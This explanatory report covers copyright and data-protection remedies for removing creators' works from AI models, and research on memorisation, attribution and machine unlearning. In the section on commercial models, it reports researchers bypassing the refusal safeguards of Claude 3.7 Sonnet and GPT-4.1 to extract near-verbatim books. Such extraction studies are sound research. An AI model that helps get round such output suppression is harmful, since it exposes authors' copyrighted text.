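A week before the OpenAI ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that anyone trained the model in Britain. It argued instead that Stability was importing an infringing copy by making the weights available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article" under British law. But an infringing copy must have contained the work at some point, and she found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

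She had no memorised photograph in evidence, so she and the Munich judges could both be right about their own models. In 2026, copyright scholar Mark Lemley and computer scientist A. Feder Cooper argued that a model holds a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, a test that would explain both results.

The nine lyrics would pass that test. "Mambo No. 5" probably would as well, since it took only four prompts. "Atemlos" is harder to judge. Suno returns two tracks for each prompt and gives free users ten tracks a day, so a free user would need about five weeks to match GEMA's 176 attempts, while a $10 monthly plan would easily cover them. The Munich judges thought that even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close copy, the service would harm the market because so many people use it. Lemley and Cooper's test is better suited to deciding whether a particular model contains a particular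 work, but it has the awkward consequence that a model could become a copy when researchers find a better extraction technique, even though its weights had not changed.

It would also limit what an author can demand. A developer that made her novels hard to extract would no longer hold a copy of them, even if a determined specialist could still recover some passages and their influence remained throughout the weights.

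Higher courts may change these rulings. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* confirms that OpenAI has appealed. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the judgment misunderstood its technology and that it was considering an appeal (*Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*). The Munich chamber declined to refer either case to the EU Court of Justice, whose ruling would bind all national courts.

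The Court of Justice of the European Union's first case on generative AI came from Hungary, where Like Company, which runs news websites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, said that copyright law generally permits training under the text-and-data-mining exception. According to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the judges are only now beginning to deliberate.

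The judges may not settle whether weights can contain a copy. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised them to treat the training questions as inadmissible because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. Like Company's example was a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the summary described a 25-metre pool the article never mentioned, which is hardly evidence of memorisation.

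### The European opt-out

Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining, and for material online the opt-out must be machine-readable. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises how Szpunar would apply this rule. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file in which a website lists pages that automated visitors should avoid, and he thinks a reservation in a site's terms of use could suffice if current crawlers reliably understand it. He also limits the text and data mining exception to lawful sources, so a developer cannot use it for books from pirate libraries, whether or not their authors opted out.

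Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, says that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and that developers do not respect existing tools. It proposes a European opt-out registry. A registry would suit novelists because a robots.txt file covers only the website it is on, and a novel may be on hundreds of sites that its author does not control.

The Directive does not say that a reservation applies to models already trained, and its structure suggests that a reservation does not. Article 4 permits acts of copying, so the natural time to check for a reservation is when the developer copies the work. The parties in the Suno case disputed this timing. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube between early 2023 and the first half of 2024. It argued that GEMA had to prove a machine-readable reservation for each song at that time, and that YouTube's robots.txt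 file had not contained the relevant line until at least June 2025. GEMA pointed to other reservations, including one in its own legal notice.

For a finished model, a late opt-out seems to make no difference. If the weights contain no copy of the novel, the developer is not doing anything the novelist could reserve rights over. If they do contain a copy, the Munich judges would say the text and data mining exception never covered it, so she has a claim whether or not she opted out.

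A late opt-out should still matter for the stored dataset. Article 4(2) allows developers to keep their copies only for as long as text and data mining requires. A new training run involves new copying, so an author who has since reserved her rights has a good argument that the developer must leave her books out of it. Developers replace their models often, so if a company trains its new models from scratch, her books might disappear from its products within a few years without any unlearning.

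The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that developers of models already on the market before this duty began in August 2025 need not retrain or unlearn where this is impossible for past actions, or where retrieving the necessary information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such case. The exemption implies that developers might otherwise owe unlearning, but it excused most of the models that existed.

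### Withdrawing consent to the use of personal data

European data protection law comes closest to what the novelist wants. Under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people who have consented to the processing of their personal data can withdraw that consent at any time, without giving a reason or owing compensation. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so training that a developer completed with valid consent remains lawful. But Article 17 entitles the person to have her data erased if the developer has no other legal ground for processing it.

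A novelist would first have to show that her books are personal data, which means information relating to an identifiable living person. Her name qualifies, as does most of a memoir, but a novel is a much less obvious case. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an Irish trainee accountant's written exam answers were his personal data because they reflected his knowledge and way of thinking. A novel reflects its author's thinking at least as well, but a court might hesitate to extend *Nowak* to fiction, since every published writer would then have a data protection claim over her own books.

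She would also need to have given consent in the GDPR's sense. Developers that scrape the web usually rely on their "legitimate interests" instead, and a company with a signed licence would probably rely on the contract. Article 7(3) does not apply to either ground. She has a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the developer must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. This can also lead to erasure, but the developer can contest the objection first.

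Regulators have disagreed on whether the GDPR applies to model weights. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, so people can exercise their data rights over its inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining that data from it, by extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. This assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Otherwise, the GDPR applies to the model.

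Like Lemley and Cooper, the Board asks how easily training data can be extracted from a model, but its test can cover data that is harder to extract. If only a determined specialist could recover a passage, the model might not be a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test but could well be personal data under the Board's.

The Board considers that an authority could order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. However, if the developer makes the model anonymous before deploying it, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. The Board also mentions unlearning as a possible response when people show that a model has memorised their data.

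The GDPR has modest practical value for the novelist. It could help her remove her address, or a memoir that the model recites. But it exempts processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information, and a developer would certainly cite that exemption if she asked it to erase a published book. The GDPR is better than copyright in one respect, because Article 19 requires whoever erases data to notify everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If that duty covers released weights, a removal request to one company could eventually reach others that built on its model.

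### Destruction and deletion in the United States

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act could go further than anything GEMA requested. It allows a court that finds infringement to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of the infringing copies, and of articles such as plates, moulds and masters from which someone could make more copies. Congress had printing plates and master tapes in mind. A model that has memorised a novel would arguably qualify as both a copy and a kind of plate, while a model that only reflects the novel's influence would probably qualify as neither.

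When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of all models and training sets that incorporated its articles. Judges have discretion over whether to order destruction, and the proportionality arguments made in Munich would apply with more force in an American court considering a model worth billions of dollars. The Copyright Act also allows "other reasonable disposition", which would let a judge choose something less drastic, such as ordering the developer to unlearn the infringed works and prove it had done so. A judge would want some confidence that unlearning worked before ordering it.

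The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has already made companies delete whole models. The most relevant case is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. The company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. The Commission made it delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. In 2022 the Commission obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app for children had collected data without their parents' permission.

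These orders did not depend on memorisation. The Commission did not have to show that anyone could extract a face from Everalbum's software, because it wanted to deprive the company of the benefit of improperly obtained data. Creators with consent-based complaints want something similar, and no copyright remedy offers it as directly.

But authors can't bring such cases themselves, and the Commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices rather than copyright infringement. The models it targeted were also specialised and fairly cheap to replace, so deletion was a much milder sanction than it would be for a general-purpose model. An author's best chance might be a case where a developer broke a promise. If a developer advertised that it would remove works on request and then left them in the model, its conduct would resemble Everalbum's.

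The largest American settlement so far did not require Anthropic to change its models. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its models on books and to scan books it had bought, but not to download millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 titles, and Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval that September. HarperCollins's unnamed partner reportedly paid more, $5,000 a title, for a three-year licence.

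The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with the copies it had made from them. It did not require the company to delete, retrain or edit any model, and it did not cover the books Anthropic had bought and scanned. Authors gave up their claims over past conduct, but they can still sue over infringing outputs. If the settlement had also required unlearning, Anthropic would probably have needed to do it before destroying the files, because most unlearning methods need the text the model is supposed to forget.

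## What a single work leaves in a trained model

GEMA could show the Munich court lyrics that a model reproduced on request. Most authors who want their books removed have no such evidence, and the model may have retained a chapter, a sentence or nothing they would recognise. Researchers who tested individual books found that language models retain almost nothing of most books word for word, but retain the entire text of a few famous ones.

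### Testing a model for a book

Anyone with access to a model's weights can calculate how strongly the model expects a given sentence. The usual test takes a passage of 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50, and works out how likely the model is to continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens in the passage})$$

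The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, so it shrinks very fast as the passage gets longer. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would complete a 50-token passage about once in 200 tries, because $0.9^{50}$ is roughly 0.5%. At 30% a token, the chance would be below one in $10^{26}$. A model with even a modest chance of writing out 50 tokens of a novel has therefore almost certainly memorised them.

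In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 200 books from the Books3 dataset and 14 open-weight models. They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. They counted a continuation as memorised if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside at least one memorised continuation.

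The researchers also ran the test on books published in 2025, after the models had finished training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage of the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability of even a ten-trillionth of one per cent. Chance matches are therefore very unlikely to reach the threshold of one in 1,000.

The results varied widely from book to book. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised 96.3% of the first Harry Potter novel and 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. Every model had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Most of the 200 books were below 2%. Across randomly chosen passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% on average, even though it had memorised nearly all of the Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*.

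If the model memorized the novelist's 80,000-word books to the same extent as *Sandman Slim*, it can reproduce at most about 320 words of each, and some of those may come from the copyright page. Her economic claim under the Munich reasoning would then cover a few paragraphs in each of her 20 books.

### Repetition, size and distinctiveness

How much of a work a model memorises seems to depend mostly on how often the text is repeated in the training data. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from Llama 3 70B using only the book's first 500 tokens, and found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity. They infer that popular books appear more often in the training data, but they could not count the copies, so the evidence is correlational. Individual passages also suggest that repetition matters. The seven largest models that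 Cooper and colleagues tested, from several companies, had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat.

Larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninth as many weights as the 70B model, memorised far less of the same books. Newer Llama models also tend to memorise more than older ones of similar size. Individual books can be exceptions. By one strict measure, Pythia, a 12-billion-weight model, had memorised 0.26% of *Sandman Slim* and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 0.12%, though both figures are tiny.

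A model can often predict a conventional sentence from the rest of its training data, so it has little need to store that sentence separately. It can reproduce a distinctive one only if training on that sentence, or on copies of it, left a specific trace. Computer scientists have argued since about 2020 that models must memorise some rare examples to perform well, just as a model trained mostly on circles must have seen a star to recognise one. But an unusual style doesn't seem to be enough to make a model memorise a novel. Many of the barely memorised books have one, and a model usually has to be trained on the same unusual sentences many times before it can reproduce them.

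Developers have some control over how much of a work a model retains, for example by deleting duplicates before training, but authors have almost none. A model is likely to retain more of an author's work the better known she is.

### Undercounting and overcounting

A book's score is only the minimum share of it that the model holds, so a low score does not prove that the book is absent. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens of the original, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that the exact-match test also misses passages that the model reproduces with a word or two changed.

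It is easier to overestimate what a model has memorized than to underestimate it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training to expand plot summaries into prose. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this measure counts matches of only five words, while researchers normally require about 37. The summaries also came from the books, so they supplied names, events and sometimes exact phrases that a capable model could turn back into similar sentences.

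The serious problem is that nobody ran the whole procedure on books the models had never seen, as a control, so nobody knows how high such a book would score. One related experiment suggests it might score well above zero. After further training on made-up stories, one model still "covered" 19.4% of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the researchers themselves described as near-zero extraction. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, at around 460 words, are genuine. He published his objections because people planning lawsuits had asked him about citing the headline figure.

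*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) offers a better standard for a single book. It pairs each book from the training data with a similar one the model never saw, and counts only passages that score above a threshold set by the unseen book. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a great deal of some books but effectively none of *Killer Instinct*, whose scores almost entirely overlapped with those of its paired book. An author could ask for the same comparison to find out what a model had memorised from her novel.

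### Books inside commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model normally add output suppression to stop it from reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each one a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

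| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so part of the gap between it and the other models comes from suppressed output.

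Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States. Most other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Their extraction attempts failed on *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012, and on their control, a novel published too late for any of the models to have trained on it. For an ordinary novelist, *The Duchess War* is probably a more realistic comparison than *1984*.

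GPT-4.1 reproduced none of *A Game of Thrones* by the 100-word rule, but it wrote a version of the opening in which the same young knight faces pale creatures in a snowy wood and dies. Ahmed and colleagues noticed similar overlap in story across all the books and models, though they only looked at samples. A novelist might well mind this more than a recited paragraph, but a test for memorisation would score it as zero.

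### Influence without memorisation

To find out what a book contributed beyond recitable passages, a researcher would compare the model with one trained on everything except that book. Leave-one-out influence is the difference this makes to an output:

$$I(w, x) = d\big(\Theta_D(x),\ \Theta_{D \setminus w}(x)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the work, $x$ is a request together with the random numbers the model uses to answer it, and $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on all the data, and $\Theta_{D \setminus w}$ is the reference model when the forget set contains only $w$. If both models give the same answer, the work had no influence on that answer, just as adding a sales record that already lies on the fitted line doesn't change the line.

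Measuring a single work's effect properly requires a training run for each work. At $50 million a run, testing the novelist's books one by one would cost $1 billion. The results would still be noisy because training is partly random, and isolating one book's effect takes several runs with it and several without. Researchers have mostly estimated influence from a single trained model instead, without being able to check the estimates at full scale.

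In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a way round this for image generators in *Nature Communications*. MIT's press release, carried by WebWire as *When AI art has no author*, describes their design as a "diffusion ensemble". A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Dai and Gifford replaced the single model with many smaller ones, trained each on a different selection of the training images, and combined them to generate each picture.

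Suppose an ensemble has 12 components and each artist's pictures train six of them. To see what the ensemble would have produced without a particular artist, the researchers switch off the six components trained on her work and generate the picture again from the same noise. The other six were never trained on her work, so this removes its influence without retraining.

Dai and Gifford repeated this for every item they might remove, and called the resulting set of alternative pictures the image's counterfactual universe. They then took the alternative that differed most from the original. Its distance from the original, the counterfactual radius, is the most that any single removal could have mattered:

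$$r(x) = \max_{w} I(w, x)$$

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank steadily as the training set grew, following an inverse power law in which it is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$ for $n$ images and some positive $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were one half, a hundred times as many images would cut the radius to a tenth. They call this attribution decay. In one test they trained on public-domain art by 744 artists and generated the same picture 744 more times, leaving out one artist each time. At the largest scales, removing a single image, or everything by one artist, often left the picture essentially unchanged.

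#### How far the result reaches

The ensemble is a slightly odd stand-in for the model an artist would complain about. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) points out that switching off components leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining without the artist would. That probably strengthens the finding, since losing components should itself change the images somewhat, yet they barely changed. The more important doubt is whether ordinary models behave like ensembles, in which other components can dilute what one component learned from an artist. To check, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models at small scale and saw the same decay. They could not do this at large scale, and commercial image generators train on billions of images, so the claim about those models is an extrapolation.

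Applying this result to books is also an extrapolation. A language model that recites the first Harry Potter novel would certainly answer differently if it had never trained on any copy. Dai and Gifford claim in their title only that outputs are "often" unattributable, and memorised works are the obvious exceptions.

Removing one work at a time can miss the influence that many works have together. A generated picture may not depend on any single training image, yet change a great deal when the right thousand are removed. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) compared models retrained without 1,000 random images to models retrained without the 1,000 that a new method rated most influential for a given picture. In two of its three datasets, the random removal changed little. Removing the influential images turned one generated car into something between a car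 and a horse. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) used the same contrast to test its own method.

If one artist withdraws, removing their work might have no visible effect on the model, while removing a collecting society's whole repertoire could change what the model can make. The difference between the two is therefore larger than the sharing of costs would suggest.

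#### Easy to grant, or not worth having

A developer could welcome attribution decay. If the reference model, trained without the novelist's books, would behave almost exactly like the current one, the developer could satisfy the definition of approximate unlearning by doing nothing, unless the tolerance $\tau$ is very strict. Its lawyers might also argue that an undetectable influence causes no injury.

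This argument depends on which requests are used to measure the distance. Twenty novels make almost no difference on average across all the requests a chatbot receives, but they might make a large difference on requests that name the novelist or her characters. Those are the answers she cares about, so a fair test would have to include them.

The same finding is discouraging for the creator, because she could win her case, the developer could retrain at enormous expense, and users might notice no difference. That matters less if she objects to having contributed at all, much as a person who asks for her name to come off a petition doesn't need to show that her signature changed the outcome.

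Dai sees an irony for people who regard training as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, an artist's column on the study, answers that nobody who holds that view will accept theft as harmless because it happened on a massive scale. The study cannot settle this dispute because it measures a work's effect on outputs, not whether a company needed permission to use the work.

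Market harm may not depend on attribution either, since a novelist could lose sales to a model that would have been just as good without her work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American judge suggested that a flood of competing AI works could weigh heavily against fair use. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* notes that proving such harm takes licensing records and economists, and that comparing images would not help.

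### Where a work begins and ends in the data

Measuring leave-one-out influence requires identifying the work to leave out. The obvious forget set is the 20 files the publisher sent, but a file does not always contain exactly one work. The Books3 copy of the first Harry Potter novel ends with the first chapter of the second, so deleting the second book's file would leave that chapter in the dataset. The Books3 copy of *1984* contains an editor's foreword, which belongs to somebody else.

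A training set may contain several copies of the same work. When Llama 3.1 70B recited the Potter novel, it wrote "Mom" in places where the Books3 file has "Mum". The model had presumably learned at least partly from an American edition, so removing the Books3 file would have left another source of the same text. Software can easily find identical files, but scans with errors, different editions and translations take more work to find, and matching a translation to its original requires judging whether the two texts have the same meaning.

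A model can reproduce parts of a book it did not train on if those passages also appear elsewhere. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues found that it could complete four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They were famous passages that Coates was quoting, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The widely copied lines from *Beloved* are Morrison's own, but removing them would mean removing other people's essays and lecture notes that quote them.

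Reviews, plot summaries, fan fiction and parodies contain little of a work's wording but a lot of what makes it recognisable. Developers also increasingly train on text from other models. If a chatbot trained on a writer's novels produces a summary or a pastiche, and another company trains on that, her novels influence the second model through a document that contains none of her sentences. A search for her text would not find that document, which probably includes no record of where its contents came from.

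Each wider boundary covers more of her influence and more of other people's writing. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with photographs. A request to remove one person could cover only her portraits, her portraits and family pictures, or every picture in which she appears, even in the background. They conclude that even full retraining, the supposed gold standard, requires someone to first make a partly arbitrary decision about what to remove. Records of where each file came from would help, but Kaptur argues that they have to exist before training, since nobody can recover them from the images a model produces.

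Yavuz asked Dai whether a model could still make something like *A Bigger Splash* if a developer removed every painting by David Hockney from its training data. Dai called the case speculative but said the model could, if traces such as parodies or glimpses of the painting remained. Yavuz notes that a defendant could then argue that there was no infringement because the original played no part.

Bogen and colleagues think that a similar output from a model trained without the plaintiff's file does not show that the model produced it independently of the painting, because the model may still have learned from copies and derivative works. The reverse argument is also weak, because if the retrained model stops producing the image, the cause might be the missing painting or the randomness of another training run.

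### What removing the data leaves behind

Bogen and colleagues argue that even a developer who found every copy, quotation and summary of a work could not promise to remove what the model learned from related material. They distinguish observed information, which is stated in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from what it observed. In their example, a model is trained on text saying that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. It can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no training document states this.

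A novel's plot can survive the novel's removal from the training data. One interview mentions that the narrator of a mystery is the village doctor, and an unrelated essay on unreliable narrators lists the book among those narrated by the killer. A model trained on both could name the doctor as the murderer. Removing the novel would leave both documents in place, and a search for a sentence identifying the doctor as the murderer would find nothing to delete.

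Style is even harder to unlearn, because even the reference model could imitate the novelist to the extent that other people write like her. A developer who tried to prevent every imitation by deleting data would have to remove so much of the genre that the model would become worse at writing fiction in general.

Users can also bring the material back by pasting a chapter into a chatbot and asking for the next one. The chapter supplies the characters, plot and style, and a model that generalises well can continue from there. Bogen and colleagues cite research that calls this "ununlearning". It would also work on a model that had never trained on the novelist's writing.

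## Retraining, sharding and other methods that guarantee removal

A developer that knows exactly which files make up the forget set can always remove their influence by training a new model without them. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most research on guaranteed removal looks for ways to use less.

### Training again from scratch

To retrain without the novelist's 20 books, the developer starts again from random weights and repeats every stage of training, including the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Nobody has to check the new model for the books' influence, because it never trained on them. The guarantee weakens only if the remaining training data includes text that the old model wrote, which could carry traces of her novels into the new model.

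Developers of the largest models seldom publish what a training run costs, but Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) report in *FlexOlmo* that they trained a small model, with 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using 512 Nvidia H100 processors for three days. That is about 37,000 processor-hours, or $92,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with ten times the weights and 15 times the text would take about 5.5 million hours and cost nearly $14 million. The $50 million assumed earlier for the novelist's developer would buy 20 million hours, which is plausible for a model somewhat larger than that. These figures exclude staff, failed runs and fine-tuning.

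Retraining to remove data can also disrupt the developer's customers. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Model Disgorgement* that two training runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently enough to break products built on the first one. The researchers, who work at Amazon, conclude that retraining after every request is not viable.

### Splitting the data into shards

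The best-known way to cut the bill is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe it as a way of organising training from the start:

1. Split the training data into $S$ shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let no information pass between the models.
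3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a user, run all $S$ models and combine their outputs, for example by majority vote.
5. To remove an item, delete it from its shard, go back to the weights saved before its slice, and train that one model again from there.

Sharding is a form of exact unlearning, in which "the algorithm is the proof", as Liu puts it. The models for the other shards never trained on the deleted item, and the affected model restarts from weights saved before it trained on that item.

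The savings depend on how many shards the requests hit. If the developer assigns items at random, one request misses a given shard with probability $1 - 1/S$, and $K$ requests all miss it with probability $(1 - 1/S)^K$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right).$$

With 20 shards, it grows like this:

| Items to remove | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of a full retraining |
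|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 20 | 13 | 64% |
| 60 | 19 | 95% |
| 100 | nearly all 20 | 99% |

Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding no longer saves computation once removal requests outnumber shards three to one. They don't expect this to matter much, because people ask to remove only about one item in a million. But at that rate, a developer with a billion documents would receive about 1,000 requests and would need more than 330 shards to save any computation.

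Using more shards weakens each model, since it learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, it handled eight removal requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers it handled 18 requests 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster. It also put the right category among its top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often than a single model, which did so about 93% of the time.

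In a further test, the researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting every shard from a model already trained on other photographs. With ten shards, the loss in top-five accuracy fell below one percentage point. However, the guarantee does not cover the data used to train the starting model. This approach would suit a developer that used the novelist's books only for fine-tuning, but it would not guarantee the removal of books used in the main training run.

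Sharding is also harder for language models, because a majority vote can't combine paragraphs. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) notes that voting suits classification and devises other ways to combine outputs, such as adding up the models' numerical estimates. For text, a developer can average the probabilities that the models give each next token. Shi and colleagues tried this with models that each specialised in one kind of text, and the combination averaged 43.4 points on 24 tests, compared with 51.5 for a single model trained on everything with more computing. A sharded chatbot would also have to run 20 models for every answer. Recent work on SISA, such as *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), still uses image classifiers.

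### Where to put a prolific author

Random assignment makes it expensive to remove a novelist's 20 books. The books would land in about 13 of the 20 shards, and if training the whole system costs $50 million, retraining those shards would cost about $32 million. If the developer had kept the books together, it would retrain one shard for $2.5 million. If ten such novelists left at once, the developer would have to retrain every shard if it had scattered their books, but only about eight if it had grouped them by author.

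Slicing can reduce the cost further. Under Bourtoule and colleagues' schedule, the last of 50 slices accounts for only 2/51 of a shard's training. If her books were all in that slice, removing them would cost about $98,000, or roughly twice her licence fee, compared with a thousand times the fee for full retraining.

To group together the data most likely to be withdrawn, a developer has to predict who will ask for removal. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this with three imaginary countries whose residents request deletion at different rates. Grouping the people most likely to request it reduced retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. Licences make the prediction much easier because they have end dates. A developer could put all the HarperCollins titles in the final slice of one shard and expect to remove them around the end of 2027. It could also use a single model without shards,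 training on the licensed books last and keeping the weights from just before. That would avoid the loss of quality from splitting the data, though the developer would still have to repeat any later fine-tuning.

Achille and colleagues consider giving each source its own shard, which the developer could drop without retraining, but they warn that a model trained on uniform material will be weak and biased. A model trained only on one novelist's prose would be useless, so her books should share a shard with a lot of other people's writing.

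None of this helps with a pirated copy in another shard, or with scraped files whose author the developer can't identify before training starts.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee also requires removal requests not to depend on the published model. The novelist's request does depend on it, because she asked to leave after disliking what people made with the model. If many authors react to a model's outputs, the ones who leave will tend to be those whose work it happened to learn well, so the pattern of departures reveals something about how the original training went. None of the remaining weights would come from training on her books, but the system as a whole would no longer exactly match one retrained from scratch. The paper's fix is to draw each shard independently of the others, so that a work can land in several shards or in none.

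### Modules and data stores that detach

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, divides its weights by data owner. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains several blocks of weights and a router chooses which blocks handle each token. The developer first trains a public model on text that anyone may use, then freezes it. Each owner copies the public model's blocks and trains the copy on its own data, with the frozen model running alongside. This copy becomes the owner's module. The owner also trains a router entry, a list of numbers representing the kind of text its module suits. The developer combines the modules without further training. When an owner withdraws, the developer deletes its module and router entry.

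Shi and colleagues built this using seven collections to represent private ones, including news, code and creative writing. The complete model averaged 52.4 points on 31 tests, against 42.4 for the public model alone. On poetry, graded by another language model, it scored 62.2, against 47.8 for the public model. Switching off the news module made the model worse at writing news and changed little else.

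Keeping the data separable lowers performance modestly. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four data collections scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice the computing. With equal computing, and therefore half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3.

If the developer only plugs the modules together, detaching one is exact. No owner's data has touched anyone else's weights, so the result is the model that would have existed without that module. But Shi and colleagues got their best results by then adjusting all the router entries together on public documents that resembled the private ones, which they picked with a classifier trained on the private data. After this adjustment, a departing owner's data still slightly influences the remaining entries. The developer can remove that influence by going back to the unadjusted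 router, which lowers test scores by about one point, or by repeating the adjustment without that owner. The adjustment used 5 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for the public model.

A novelist with 20 books has too little text for this design. Each module was trained on 50 billion tokens, about 25,000 times as many as her books contain. A publisher or a collecting society might have enough text for a module, but it would have to retrain the module without an author's work whenever that author left.

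Deleting a module also doesn't remove the copies that other people have downloaded. An attempt to extract 10,000 mathematical documents from the model recovered 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never trained on them. That is a small amount, but it remains in any copy of the module that someone keeps.

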